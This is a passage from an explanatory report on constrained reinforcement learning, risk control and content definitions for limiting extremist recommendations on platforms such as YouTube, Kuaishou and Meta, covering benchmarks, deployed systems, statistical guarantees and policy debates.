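Later benchmarks produced broadly similar results. *GUARD* (2023) ranks Lagrangian methods as the safest and finds that methods like CPO earn rewards close to those of unconstrained training but are less safe. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym, describes the Lagrangian method as a dependable baseline with limitations.

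In November 2026, Yu and colleagues compared PPO-Lagrangian with their own method. In two tasks with simulated walking robots, PPO-Lagrangian finished with average costs of 22.5 and 13.5, under the limit of 25. During training, however, it was over the limit in 38.7% of updates on one task and 41.7% on the other. Their own method reduced this to 6.7% and 13.0%. A platform that trains on live traffic would expose real people to the policies that exceed the limit.

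Yu and colleagues also used 18 harder settings, in which the system's input comes from a first-person camera. PPO-Lagrangian finished over the limit in 15 of them, usually by less than 15%. With Stooke and colleagues' update, it finished over the limit in nine, by at most 5%. Yu and colleagues' method met the limit in all 18, but they took the results for the older algorithms from archived runs.

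All these comparisons use average costs, which can hide very bad cases. *Saute RL* (2022) also reports the distribution of costs, for a simulated car. Under CPO the average cost was 16.75, but the worst 1% of runs had costs of 73 or more. Stooke and colleagues' update had a lower average, 13.72, but its worst 1% had costs of 83 or more. *Saute RL*'s own method gives the policy its remaining safety budget as an input, which cut the average to 0.22 and the 99th percentile to zero while losing only about 3% of the task reward. In a recommender, this would mean tracking how many extremist items each user has seen. However, a version of this method broke the limit in 11 of Yu and colleagues' 18 settings.

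Robots also provide far more data about how often a policy is unsafe. Ray and colleagues updated their simpler robots' policies after every 30,000 steps, of which the limit allows 750 to be unsafe. A limit of 0.001 would allow 30 extremist items in 30,000 recommendations. If the items appear independently, chance alone would typically change that count by about 18%, compared with under 4% for the robots, and the penalty for extremist items would fluctuate with it. A large platform could use bigger batches, but it would then make more extremist recommendations before each change to the penalty.

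### Guardrails on YouTube

YouTube uses constraints of this general kind. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a reinforcement learning system that ranks videos for long-term user satisfaction while keeping several secondary objectives above minimum levels. Mathematically, each minimum is a cost limit with the sign reversed. YouTube launched the system on its watch page, then on its home page and in Shorts, its short-video feed.

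The engineers first gave each secondary objective a fixed weight, and often had to search for new weights after adding a feature or changing the model. The system now updates the weights during training, choosing the smallest adjustment that keeps each objective above its threshold. It checks each objective indirectly, by promoting a few random candidates to the top of people's recommendations and measuring how well its ranking scores correlate with what users did.

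Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, tested a later method that searches for new weights regularly, for example daily. They altered a ranking model in a way known to reduce one of the secondary metrics. In a live experiment, the metric fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with automatic weights.

This is good evidence for part of Ray and colleagues' argument against fixed penalties. On a real platform, a change to the model made a hand-set weight inadequate, and a system that aimed at a target level corrected most of the resulting drop in the metric. The remaining drop was almost three times the 0.8% change that a routine retraining causes, so even this system did not hold the metric exactly where the engineers wanted it.

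Neither paper explains what YouTube is protecting. Chang and colleagues describe the metric in this test only as "a video property". They mention "responsibility" as an example of an objective recommenders often have, so some of YouTube's guardrails could concern harmful content, but neither paper confirms this.

### Kuaishou's constrained recommender

*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, by researchers at Kuaishou, describes a policy that maximises watch time while keeping likes, comments and other responses above minimum levels.

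They argue that the usual Lagrangian approach works poorly for this problem. Every video produces some watch time, but a user might scroll through dozens without liking or sharing any. If one model learns to predict the weighted sum of these responses, watch time dominates and the model learns little about the rest. Each extra constraint also adds another multiplier to search for, and testing each set of values requires a long training run.

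Their alternative has separate prediction models, called *critics*, for each kind of response. Training then has two stages. In the first, the system learns a policy for each secondary response, such as one that seeks only likes. In the second, it learns a policy that maximises watch time while staying close to the policies from the first stage. With a single secondary policy $\pi_2$, the solution is

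$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_2(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{A_1(s,a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $A_1$ is a video's advantage in watch time. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the final policy closer to $\pi_2$.

A policy trained to stay close to one that obeys a limit can still exceed that limit. Suppose a company adapted the method to extremist content, and its first-stage policy showed the extremist video from the earlier example 0.1% of the time. That video's lead of two minutes would multiply its odds by $e^{2/\lambda}$. The final policy would show it 0.73% of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.12% of the time with $\lambda = 10$. It moves towards the limit as $\lambda$ grows but never quite reaches it.

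The researchers tested the method on a public dataset with 68 million records of people using a short-video app. Besides likes and comments, the dataset includes a rare negative reaction called "hate", which users gave to fewer than one video in 2,000. This reaction means that a user disliked the video, not that the video contained hateful content. The table gives estimated changes relative to a model that imitates the app's existing policy.

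| Method | Watch time | Likes | Comments | "Hate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian baseline | +1.70% | +12.57% | +12.5% | +28.1% |
| Same, with separate critics | +1.14% | +11.04% | +5.83% | −8.49% |
| Two-stage method | +2.23% | +18.80% | +15.6% | −18.83% |

The Lagrangian baseline improved all the common signals but made the rare negative one much worse. The researchers attribute this to the plentiful data drowning out the sparse data, and the second row supports their explanation, because separate critics reduced the rare signal instead of increasing it. Extremist content is about as rare, so a system meant to limit it can improve by every measure a company usually watches while the harm increases.

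The size of the increase is much less certain. Under another metric, reported in an appendix, the baseline raised "hate" by only 2.45%, while separate critics still reduced it by 7.36% and the two-stage method by 1.24%. The changes have the same direction under both metrics but differ in size, which is unsurprising for such a rare signal.

The baseline also differed slightly from the Lagrangian method in the two-video example. The researchers describe it as using multipliers chosen in advance, so it resembles a fixed penalty more than one that rises until the policy stays within the limit. A rising penalty might have brought "hate" back down. But it works by steering the policy away from videos with a high predicted cost, so it helps little when the model has barely learned to predict that cost. Keeping separate estimates of reward and cost, as the textbook formula does, avoids this particular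 failure.

Kuaishou then compared the methods on its live app, training each for a couple of days and measuring the results within one day. The two-stage method raised watch time by 0.379%, shares by 3.376% and downloads by 1.733% over the existing system, but reduced comments by 0.619%. The Lagrangian baseline raised watch time by 0.309% but reduced shares by 0.707% and comments by 1.313%. On this app, changes of 0.1% in watch time and 1% in the other responses are statistically significant. The researchers did not report results for "hate" in the live test.

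Kuaishou fully launched the two-stage method, so constrained reinforcement learning can work in a large commercial recommender. But the method's constraints protect one form of engagement from another. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Zhan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, says that responses such as shares and comments "could be sacrificed mildly" for watch time, which is presumably not how a company would describe a safety limit.

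### Viral videos in OneRec

Kuaishou came closer to constraining unwanted content with OneRec, its generative recommender. The *OneRec Technical Report* describes a problem with content farms, accounts that mostly repost and clip other people's videos. Without a filter after the model, OneRec recommended many more of these videos than the older system had. The engineers chose a target share, $f$. When content-farm videos exceed it, the system multiplies their reward by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

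$$r' = \alpha r.$$

This reduced exposure to the videos by 9.59%, while watch time and time spent on the app stayed stable.

The adjustment resembles a Lagrangian penalty that is either on or off, and it does not guarantee that the share returns to $f$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a content-farm video's reward drops from 0.9 to 0.45, which is still higher than an ordinary video's reward of 0.4. A Lagrange multiplier would keep rising until the share fell, but $\alpha$ is a fixed number that someone has to choose. The report does not include the values of $f$ and $\alpha$, or a result showing whether the share ended up below the target.

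A reduction of about 9.6% may be enough for content farms, because their videos are of uneven quality rather than dangerous and Kuaishou only wants to show fewer of them. If a platform made 100,000 extremist recommendations a week, the same reduction would leave about 90,400.

### No published limit on extremist content

No company appears to have published an account of a live recommender trained under a limit on extremist content. Kuaishou's two systems constrain engagement signals and content farms, and YouTube has not disclosed what its guardrails cover. A Google workshop paper by Singh and colleagues has a similar aim, but it concerns "health risk" more generally.

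YouTube has the most obvious reason to build such a system. It already has a classifier for borderline videos, a 0.5% target for the share of views that come from recommending them, and software that adjusts ranking weights to meet targets. It could have combined these without announcing it.

Some researchers doubt that a Lagrangian penalty is enough. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), which names extremism as one of the harms it addresses, argues that constrained training suppresses harmful content only while the penalty lasts. Once the penalty decays and similar circumstances return, the recommender can spread the same material again. The two-video app also returns to the extremist video each time the penalty drops below 2.

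## Filters, risk guarantees and cautious exploration

Before ranking, a platform can remove the extremist videos it has correctly identified, so it does not need training under a constraint to handle them. The difficulty is with extremist videos that it has missed or cannot confidently classify, and with uploads too new for anyone to have checked.

### Removing and demoting videos

A filter estimates how likely each video is to be extremist and removes those above a threshold. In the two-video app, a filter that recognised the extremist video would end exposure immediately, whereas the Lagrangian method took 21 rounds. Engineers can update a filter without retraining the recommender, and changing the number of points awarded per minute of watch time does not weaken the filter.

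But a filter doesn't control how often people see the videos it misses. If it catches 95 of 100 extremist videos, the ranker might show the other five to a few dozen people or to a million. If fans watch them for a long time, training on engagement favours showing them to the larger audience. A perfect filter would solve this problem, although people could still find such videos elsewhere.

A constraint protects against videos the filter misses only if it is based on better or later information than the filter's classifier provides, such as reviewers' judgements of videos people have already seen.

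A stricter filter catches more extremist videos but also removes more news reports and documentaries. Platforms such as YouTube demote borderline videos instead of removing them. A simple form of demotion multiplies a video's ranking score by a fixed factor, say 0.5, but this has the least effect on the people most drawn to such videos. If the score is the expected number of minutes watched, a borderline video that a typical viewer would watch for 3 minutes drops to a score of 1.5 and ranks below an ordinary video with a score of 4. For a fan who would watch it for 10 minutes, the score drops to 5 and the video still ranks above the ordinary one.

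### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

*Conformal risk control* is a statistical method for setting a filter's threshold so that average harm stays below a chosen level. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, applied it to data from Kuaishou. They counted a video as unwanted if the user pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" on it.

The data suggest that ranking by engagement would not keep flagged videos out of users' feeds, because users watched about as much of the videos they flagged as of other videos. On Kuaishou, about 8% of the users who had flagged any videos were shown one of them again.

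The method works with any trained recommender:

1. Engineers set aside records from $n$ users, including which videos each user flagged. These records are the *calibration data*.
2. They give every video a score for each user, with higher scores for videos more worth keeping. The filter removes videos that score below a trial threshold $\lambda$, and the ranker fills each user's list from the rest.
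3. They calculate what share of each list the user flagged, and average this over the $n$ users to get $\hat{R}(\lambda)$.
4. They try other thresholds and choose the lowest one that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable share. The term $1/(n+1)$ allows for the worst case, in which the next user flags the entire list.

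With 999 users and a limit of 1%, the measured average can be at most about 0.9%. For the video app's limit of 0.1%, 999 users would be enough only if they flagged nothing. With 99,999 users, the measured average could be as high as 0.099%.

The expected flagged share for a new user is then at most $\alpha$, however the ranker works. As with the average limit in a constrained Markov decision process, a few users can still see far more flagged content than the rest. The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which roughly means that swapping new users with calibration users would make no statistical difference. It also requires that raising the threshold never increases the flagged share.

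That last condition can fail. In an example from De Toni and colleagues, a ranker gives an unwanted video a score of 5 and three harmless videos a score of 1. A list of all four is 25% unwanted, but a threshold of 2 removes the harmless ones and leaves a list that is 100% unwanted. The paper mentions a fix, which is to use the highest flagged share found at a given threshold or any stricter one. In this example, the fix would remove all four videos.

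The same thing could happen with extremist videos if the filter used predicted watch time as its score, because fans watch them for longer. De Toni and colleagues note that the filter can use a different score from the ranker's, such as the probability that the user will not flag the video.

Filtering can leave a list too short, so the method fills the gaps with videos the user has already watched and not flagged. Kuaishou users flagged 0.11% of repeated videos only on seeing them again, and in at least three-quarters of these cases they had skipped the video the first time. The method therefore accepts a replacement only if the user watched more than a minimum share of it.

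The test used logged data from 5,657 users and about 118,000 videos, with lists of 20. When the method required any watch time above zero, the flagged share fell by at least the requested amount with all four scoring models. Without that requirement, the method missed its targets. Replacing videos preserved ranking quality better than removing them, but both approaches lost some unseen videos that users would have wanted. To eliminate unwanted videos completely, the method had to remove or replace everything on the list.

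This method is hard to use against extremism mainly because it relies on users' flags. People who enjoy extremist videos are unlikely to flag them, so the measured risk for those people would be close to zero however many the app recommended. The method would also treat an extremist video as a safe replacement if a fan had watched it to the end. A company could use reviewers' labels instead of flags without changing the mathematics, but it would need enough labelled videos to calibrate the threshold.

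### When users or content change

Exchangeability is hard to maintain on a live platform. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) addresses cases where the choice of threshold changes later data. For example, when a filter removes extremists' videos, the uploaders may change the titles and footage until the videos pass. The calibration data then no longer match what people upload. De Toni and colleagues recommend updating the threshold periodically, and assume each user's idea of unwanted content stays the same.

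*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that the guarantee can fail badly on text from language models. When the data changed, both a fixed threshold and a method that adjusts as it goes missed the target in 14 of 16 tests. A stricter monitor, which withheld any output it could not certify, met the target in all 16. Where the target was achievable, the monitor still released 65–97% of outputs.

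The monitor required data on the risk of the outputs it withheld as well as those it released. The paper proves that if a system measures harm only in what it releases, and the data can change in any way, no method that releases anything can be guaranteed to stay within the limit. User flags have this weakness, because people can flag only what they have seen. Reviewers can also check videos the filter removed, so a company that wants its guarantee to hold under such changes would have to keep labelling videos it does not show.

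Even without such changes, a guarantee on average risk can allow a filter calibrated on a particular dataset to exceed the limit. Suppose a company calibrates its filter ten times with a risk limit of 0.001. Nine of the resulting filters have a risk of 0.0005 and one has a risk of 0.005. The average is 0.00095, which is within the limit, but the last filter's risk is five times the limit.

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that limits the probability of such a failure instead. The method compares several versions of a policy and adds a safety margin to each one's estimated risk. The margin has to cover the largest underestimate among all the versions, because a company that picks the most engaging version that looks safe will tend to pick one whose risk it has underestimated. The method also accounts for how each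 new policy changes the data that the next one learns from. However, it requires a fallback policy already known to be safe, and its guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds only as the amount of data grows, so a newly launched recommender would have the least protection.

### Trying new videos

A new upload has no watch history, user flags or reviewer's label, so a filter has to rely on the video itself and what the platform knows about the uploader. A recommender that explores may therefore show some people an extremist video before anyone has labelled it.

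Suppose the app with a million users devotes a tenth of its 100 million weekly recommendations to new uploads. If one upload in 1,000 is extremist and the filter misses a fifth of these, exploration produces

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.2 = 2{,}000$$

extremist recommendations a week. This is small beside a limit of 100,000, but a limit of zero would rule out exploration altogether. More exposure could follow if the early viewers include fans, whose long watch times lead the ranker to promote the video before a reviewer has looked at it.

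In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) offer a method for trying new items. They call a policy safe if its reward stays above a threshold, which they set at 95% of the existing policy's reward in their film simulation. Before launch, they reweight the existing policy's logs to get a cautious estimate of the new policy's reward. If the estimate is too low, training pushes the new policy towards imitating the existing policy's successful choices.

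In that simulation, built from real film ratings, their basic method never fell below the threshold when tested with a range of existing policies. But it recommended almost no new films, because the existing policy's logs had no record of them.

Their second method, DEPSUE, deploys a series of policies and lets later ones use up any surplus from earlier ones. Suppose the existing policy earns 1.00 and the threshold is 0.95. If the first new policy earns 1.05, the second needs only 0.85 to keep the average at 0.95. The guarantee therefore applies to the average over all rounds so far, and a single round can fall well below the threshold.

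Kiyohara and colleagues also tested DEPSUE on a dataset of documents and topic labels, treating the labels as items to recommend. Two standard methods without DEPSUE's safeguard fell below the threshold in every run. With five rounds, DEPSUE stayed above the threshold in all 30 runs when the existing policy was poor or average, and in 28 of 30 when the policy was already good.

In that last case, a much simpler rule did better than DEPSUE. The rule followed the old policy 95% of the time and otherwise picked a new item at random. It earned 97.8% of the old reward, compared with 96.8% for DEPSUE, and recommended about twice as many new items. With the two weaker policies, DEPSUE beat the simple rule on both measures.

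### Two meanings of "safe"

*Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (Gupta, 2025) defines safety much as Kiyohara and colleagues do. A new ranking policy is safe if it performs at least as well as the one in use. This protects a company from launching a recommender that its users like less, but it does not ensure that the recommender avoids harmful content, and the two goals can conflict.

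In the two-video app, a policy that shows only the mainstream video earns 4 minutes per recommendation, and one that shows only the extremist video earns 6. Replacing the first policy with the second would therefore pass a test that compares the new policy's reward with the old one's. If the existing policy instead shows each video half the time, it earns 5 minutes, and removing the extremist video reduces this to 4, or 80% of the old reward. A test that requires at least 95% of the old reward would classify the policy that removes extremist content as unsafe.

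Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use "safe" in the sense that OpenAI's researchers intended. Their method limits the expected rate at which a new policy breaks a rule, such as a rule against false medical claims. It starts from an old policy $\pi_0$ whose violation rate is acceptable and restricts how far the new policy $\pi$ can depart from it:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid s) \propto \min\left(\pi(a \mid s),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid s)\right).$$

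If the old policy recommends a video once in 10,000 times and $\beta$ is 3, the new one can recommend it about three times in 10,000, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The method starts with a small $\beta$ and increases it until the violation rate, estimated from reweighted data from earlier policies, would exceed the limit.

This cap lets a system try rare actions more often, but not actions the old policy never took. If $\pi_0$ is zero for a new upload, the cap is zero for any value of $\beta$. A platform would need an old policy that already gave new uploads a small chance of being recommended, and evidence that the policy's violation rate was acceptable.

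Prinster and colleagues tested their method on a simulated task modelled on designing biological molecules, not on a recommender. Without the method, the share of proposed sequences that broke the rules rose above 80%. The method kept violations under control, and moderate limits slightly improved the results because the system wasted fewer attempts. A recommender might not benefit in this way, because an extremist video can earn engagement while breaking the rule.

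### Limits that depend on the user

People can also tell a recommender what they want to avoid. In *SafeCRS*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained film and game recommendation chatbots to respect these preferences. They took real requests for recommendations from Reddit, used a language model to assign each one a sensitivity, such as an aversion to gore, and added a sentence expressing it to the conversation.

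Their safety scorer for films uses parental-guide ratings from the film site IMDb, which grade five kinds of content from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Each sensitivity gives these categories different weights:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{3\sum_i w_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the film's grade in category $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight. For someone who dislikes gore, violence has a weight of 1 and frightening scenes 0.3. A film graded 2 for violence and 1 for frightening scenes has a risk of $2.3/3.9 = 0.59$, below the cut-off of 0.66. But the scorer raises the risk to 1 if volunteers on the website Does the Dog Die? have tagged the film with something the user wants to avoid, such as excessive gore. For games, it uses official age ratings and content descriptions.

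Training has two stages. In the first, the scorer removes unsafe titles from lists written by GPT-4o, and the chatbot learns to explain the removals briefly and then give the remaining titles. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards the chatbot for matching Reddit users' recommendations and for listing exactly ten titles, and penalises unsafe ones. The penalty for an unsafe title is twice as large in first place as in third. Matches are rare, and the more frequent safety and length signals could outweigh them, so the method rescales each kind of reward separately before adding them up.

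The table compares four trained models with GPT-5.2, which had no special training for this task. "Violations" is the share of the top five recommendations that the scorer rated unsafe for the user. "Matches" is the share of Reddit users' suggestions that appeared in the model's top ten.

| Model | Violations, films | Matches, films | Violations, games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.1% | 13.8% | 4.0% |
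| SafeCRS, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2% | 11.1% | 1.9% |
| SafeCRS, Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| SafeCRS, Llama-3.2-3B | 1.8% | 10.0% | 5.5% |
| SafeCRS, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 9.2% | 7.7% |

For films, the training removed nearly all violations but also led to fewer matches. Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which cut the Llama-3.1-8B model's violations from 21.8% to 2.2%. For games, only the two largest SafeCRS models had fewer violations than GPT-5.2.

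The scorer is meant to treat titles with incomplete records as unsafe, so that a chatbot cannot avoid penalties by recommending obscure films. About 8% of the smallest model's film recommendations had incomplete records, but its reported violation rate in the top ten was 0.06%, so the reported rate must exclude them. People checked a sample of recommendations from two of the models and found violation rates below 0.5%. In a separate check of 50 test cases, however, they judged that only 74% of the reference answers respected the user's request. Training rewarded matches with these answers, so it may have rewarded some unsuitable films.

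SafeCRS penalizes violations but sets no limit on them. Doubling the safety weight from its default reduced the Llama-3.1-8B model's violations in the top ten from 0.87% to 0.60%.

The same approach would be harder to apply to extremist videos because volunteers and rating boards don't describe each new upload. If a video app treated every video without a record as unsafe, it could not recommend new uploads. The chatbot also relies on users to express their sensitivities, and someone who seeks out extremist videos is unlikely to ask to avoid them.

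## Deciding what counts and how much is allowed

Extremism has no agreed scale, whereas volunteers can grade a film for gore because people broadly agree on what gore is. Before an algorithm can restrict extremist recommendations, a company has to decide which content counts toward the limit, how much each item counts, whose exposure to include and where to set the limit.

### Three definitions and four cases

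Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy for Facebook and Instagram applies to people, groups and violent events that the company has designated. Meta removes "glorification" of them, which includes calling their violence justified, celebrating it as an achievement or wishing to join in. It also removes support, such as fundraising or recruiting, and any account that claims to represent them. The policy treats Nazism and three forms of white supremacism or separatism in much the same way. News reports, neutral discussion and condemnation may stay up if the user's intent is clear.

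The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* gives a legal definition of "seriously harmful" material. It includes anything that advocates for or supports a listed terrorist organisation, and anything that "counsels, promotes, encourages, urges or praises a terrorist act". A separate list, for children only, adds pornography and material that promotes hostile attitudes towards women, among other things. Parliament amended the draft before passing it in November.

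Researchers often use a list of channels to decide which videos count as extremist. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues gave every YouTube video in their browser study its channel's label, such as "extremist" or "alternative".

The table applies the three definitions to the same cases.

| Case | Meta's rule | Australian draft | List of channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A news report with a bystander's footage of people being shot in a terrorist attack | Removed, if Meta has designated the attack | Not covered, since reporting an attack is not praising it | Not counted on a news channel |
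| A historian's lecture that plays and analyses an al-Qaeda recruitment video | Allowed, if the purpose is clear | Not covered | Not counted on a university's channel |
| A coded antisemitic meme from a new, anonymous account | Removed if a reviewer spots a reference to Nazism; otherwise left to Meta's separate rules on hateful conduct | Usually not covered | Not counted |
| An influencer who tells young men that women should obey them but never mentions violence | Allowed by this rule, unless Meta designates the influencer | Covered for children only | Counted as "alternative" if the channel is listed |

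The definitions treat the news footage differently. Meta bans images of the moment of a designated attack on visible victims, whoever posts them, while the Australian draft's definition depends on what a video encourages. Later versions of the bill also excluded some material from the duty. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) discusses public-interest and religious material in connection with these exclusions.

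The lecture passes all three tests, but only just under Meta's. A historian may explain why al-Qaeda's members thought their violence was politically logical, but saying that this logic made the violence reasonable is glorification, even though the two statements might use almost the same words. Meta counts it as support if a student posts 30 seconds of the recruitment video with no caption. The same footage can have a cost of 0 or 1 depending on the text around it, so a classifier that examines only the video will get some cases wrong.

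Under the Australian draft, the influencer's cost would be 1 for a child and 0 for an adult, so the app would have to know or guess each user's age. According to *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions* (Goel, 2026), the law as passed clarifies that "hostile attitudes" include depicting women as inferior, which seems to cover this influencer.

A list of channels is the easiest of the three to apply because nobody has to judge intent. It suited a study that followed people for five months. A constraint based on it would be easy to evade, since an uploader can open a new channel, and it would also count harmless videos. Joe Rogan's podcast is on the "alternative" list, so an episode about boxing counts the same as one about vaccines.

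### How much an item should cost

Assigning a cost of 1 to extremist items and 0 to everything else leaves out borderline content. Which posts are borderline depends on the platform's rules, so the category shifts when a platform changes a rule.

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that people engaged more with content the closer it came to being banned, wherever the company drew the line, even when they later said they disliked it. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage but disputes his description of the pattern as "natural", and argues that recommenders help create it by rewarding people who post such content. YouTube, by contrast, says it has not found its own borderline videos to be more engaging on average, though outsiders cannot easily check either company's claim.

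If Zuckerberg is right, a cost of 0 or 1 has an unwelcome effect. Suppose each video has a score $x$ between 0 and 1 for how close it is to extremism, the platform's line is at 0.8, and people watch for $4 + 2x$ minutes. A policy that may not cross the line does best by recommending videos just below it, which hold viewers for almost 5.6 minutes. A cost that grows with the score avoids this. With a cost of $x^2$ and a price of $\lambda$, training maximises

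$$4 + 2x - \lambda x^2,$$

and the best score is $x = 1/\lambda$. At a price of 4, the policy prefers videos with a score of 0.25, which people watch for 4.5 minutes.

But the graded cost also penalises videos that break no rule. An angry speech about immigration might score 0.5, leading the recommender to show some viewers a cooking lesson instead, even though the platform allows such speeches.

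Severity raises a similar problem. Meta sorts groups into two tiers and removes less for those in the second, which includes rebels who fight soldiers but don't target civilians. This ranks severity without assigning the numbers a constrained recommender would need. If an execution video counts as 10 toward the limit and a coded meme counts as 1, the policy may show ten memes in place of one execution video. Somebody would have to defend that ratio unless each type had its own limit.

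### Whose exposure counts

A limit on the average number of extremist recommendations per user must specify which users to average over. A global average can stay within the limit while users in one country receive far more. For example, an app with 100 million users and a limit of 0.1 per user per week is allowed to recommend 10 million extremist items a week. All of them could go to 2 million users in a country at civil war, five each, without breaking the limit. A separate limit for each country would prevent this, provided the company had enough reviewers who spoke the local languages.

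Deciding whether to count recommendations to people who want such content is harder. In the browser study, a limit that ignored subscribers to extremist channels would have excluded 45% of the recommendations for those channels. Ignoring subscribers respects adults' right to choose what they watch, but some of the people harmed by extremism never use the app and cannot consent to what it shows.

In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) raise the same difficulty with dieting videos. They leave open whether a platform should refuse a user's request for these videos if it can infer that the user has an eating disorder and research shows that the videos make such people worse. Extremist content also endangers other people, which strengthens the case for refusing, but the viewer is expressing a political interest rather than a symptom, which weakens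 it.

### Zero, or some other number

A limit of zero is the easiest to announce, because no company wants to explain why it allows any terrorist propaganda. But nobody can identify all of it, so a company gets closer to zero mainly by treating more of the doubtful material as extremist.

Suppose 1,000 of the million videos uploaded in a day are extremist. A filter might catch 900 of them while also flagging 2,000 lawful videos. At a stricter setting, it might catch 990 but flag 20,000 lawful ones. The stricter setting flags 18,000 more lawful videos to catch 90 more extremist ones, or 200 for each, and it still misses ten.

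The lawful videos lost this way tend to be journalism, history, satire and arguments against extremism, because these mention extremists. Meta says in *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, updated in October 2026, that it supports some of this material with training and advertising credits for groups that make videos challenging extremist narratives. It also concedes there that technology can't always tell glorification from criticism rooted in a particular culture.

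Meta already removes posts about its most dangerous category of groups when the user's intent is unclear. The Centre for Law and Democracy (2026), which campaigns for free expression, calls this "clearly overbroad" and argues that a restriction on speech must be clear enough for people to know in advance what they may say. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, found that Meta's approach to the Arabic word *shaheed* too often led to the removal of posts by Arabic speakers. The word is often translated as "martyr", but many of its meanings express no approval. News of violence was among the material at risk of removal.

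Any limit above zero avoids some of these losses but is hard to defend in public. With a million users, an average limit of 0.1 extremist recommendations per user per week permits 100,000 a week, and critics can report that total. YouTube's target for borderline content, 0.5% of views, allows five million views in every billion. The difficulty of defending such numbers is probably why YouTube published a target for borderline videos, which it permits, but not for terrorist ones.

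Other industries do publish limits of this kind. Albanese and Wells compare the new duty to safety standards for cars, toys and food in *My feed, My Way*, the Australian government's announcement of its draft. Food regulators allow small amounts of lead because removing every trace is impossible. The comparison fails because people have a right to publish most of the videos that a strict limit would suppress, and there is no similar right to put lead in food.

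Instead of choosing an absolute number, a company could measure how much extremist content its recommender adds. Suppose people who see only accounts they follow get 0.04 extremist items per 100, and people with the recommended feed get 0.1. The company could promise to bring the second figure down to the first. This promise is easier to explain, since it only commits the recommender to making things no worse. But people who choose a following-only feed may differ from everyone else. The experiment on X also showed that past recommendations can shape whom people follow, so the baseline would include some of the effect the company wanted to measure.

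### The argument about free expression

Meta argued for looser rules in a January 2025 statement titled "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes". It said it removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. At two million removals a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 mistaken removals a day.

The statement announced that Meta was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States and dropping restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender. Meta would keep using automated systems to look for illegal and high-severity material, including terrorism, but would generally wait for a complaint before acting on lesser violations. It also said it would remove most demotions of posts that its systems predicted might break the rules, and would require more confidence before applying the rest.

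In terms of a constraint, Meta kept counting terrorist content toward the limit as before but gave borderline content less weight, in many cases none. One serious argument for this is that automated penalties fall on posts that may be lawful, and the people who wrote them often never find out. Rules about contested political subjects also make a company the judge of which opinions are acceptable, which is an uncomfortable role for a business that serves people on both sides.

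Critics mainly object that complaints are a poor way to find hateful material, because a recommender sends it mostly to people who enjoy it. Watchdogs and journalists who tested Instagram in 2026 found plenty of it still circulating, although their tests were small. In April 2025, the Oversight Board criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily and publishing nothing about their effect on human rights.

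Critics also dispute that fewer rules mean more speech. Stray and colleagues describe a tension between free expression and safety, since people may feel threatened if others can say anything they like. Someone who gets abuse after every post may stop posting, and a count of mistaken removals does not include that lost speech.

A constraint on recommendations is milder than removal, because the video stays online and people can still search for it. This partly answers the free-expression objection, but less so on an app where the recommender picks nearly everything people see, since a video the policy avoids will have hardly any viewers. The uploader also has less chance to appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give people reasons when they demote a post for breaking the law or the platform's rules. But a trained policy may make a video slightly less likely to appear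 in millions of feeds without anyone having made a decision about that video.

### Who decides now

Meta decides through an internal process which groups its rule covers on Facebook and Instagram. The stricter tier draws partly on US government lists of terrorists and drug traffickers. Meta says it keeps its own list secret for legal and security reasons and to stop the groups from evading enforcement. Users therefore have to follow the rule without being able to see Meta's list of the groups it covers.

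The rule also changes over time. For years Meta banned "praise" of listed groups. In 2023 it replaced this with a ban on "glorification" and distributed the new wording internally before publishing it (The Intercept, 2023). Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals (DOI) Policy Update* describes more room for discussing elections, peace agreements and human rights. Since January 2024, groups can also come off Meta's list if they give up violence and are not on the US lists.

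These changes are sensible, but they can bring a company under a numerical limit without changing what users see. Suppose recorded exposure is 0.12 items per user and the limit is 0.1. If a new definition excludes a quarter of those items, recorded exposure falls to 0.09 and the company complies. A limit means little unless the definition is fixed along with it or the company recalculates old figures whenever the definition changes.

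Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* has a section on the prevalence of terrorism and organised hate. The section leaves out groups involved in mass murder, which Meta's removal rule covers, so even within one company the definition used for enforcement is wider than the one used for reporting.

### What the laws require

None of the three main laws sets a number that could serve as $d$.

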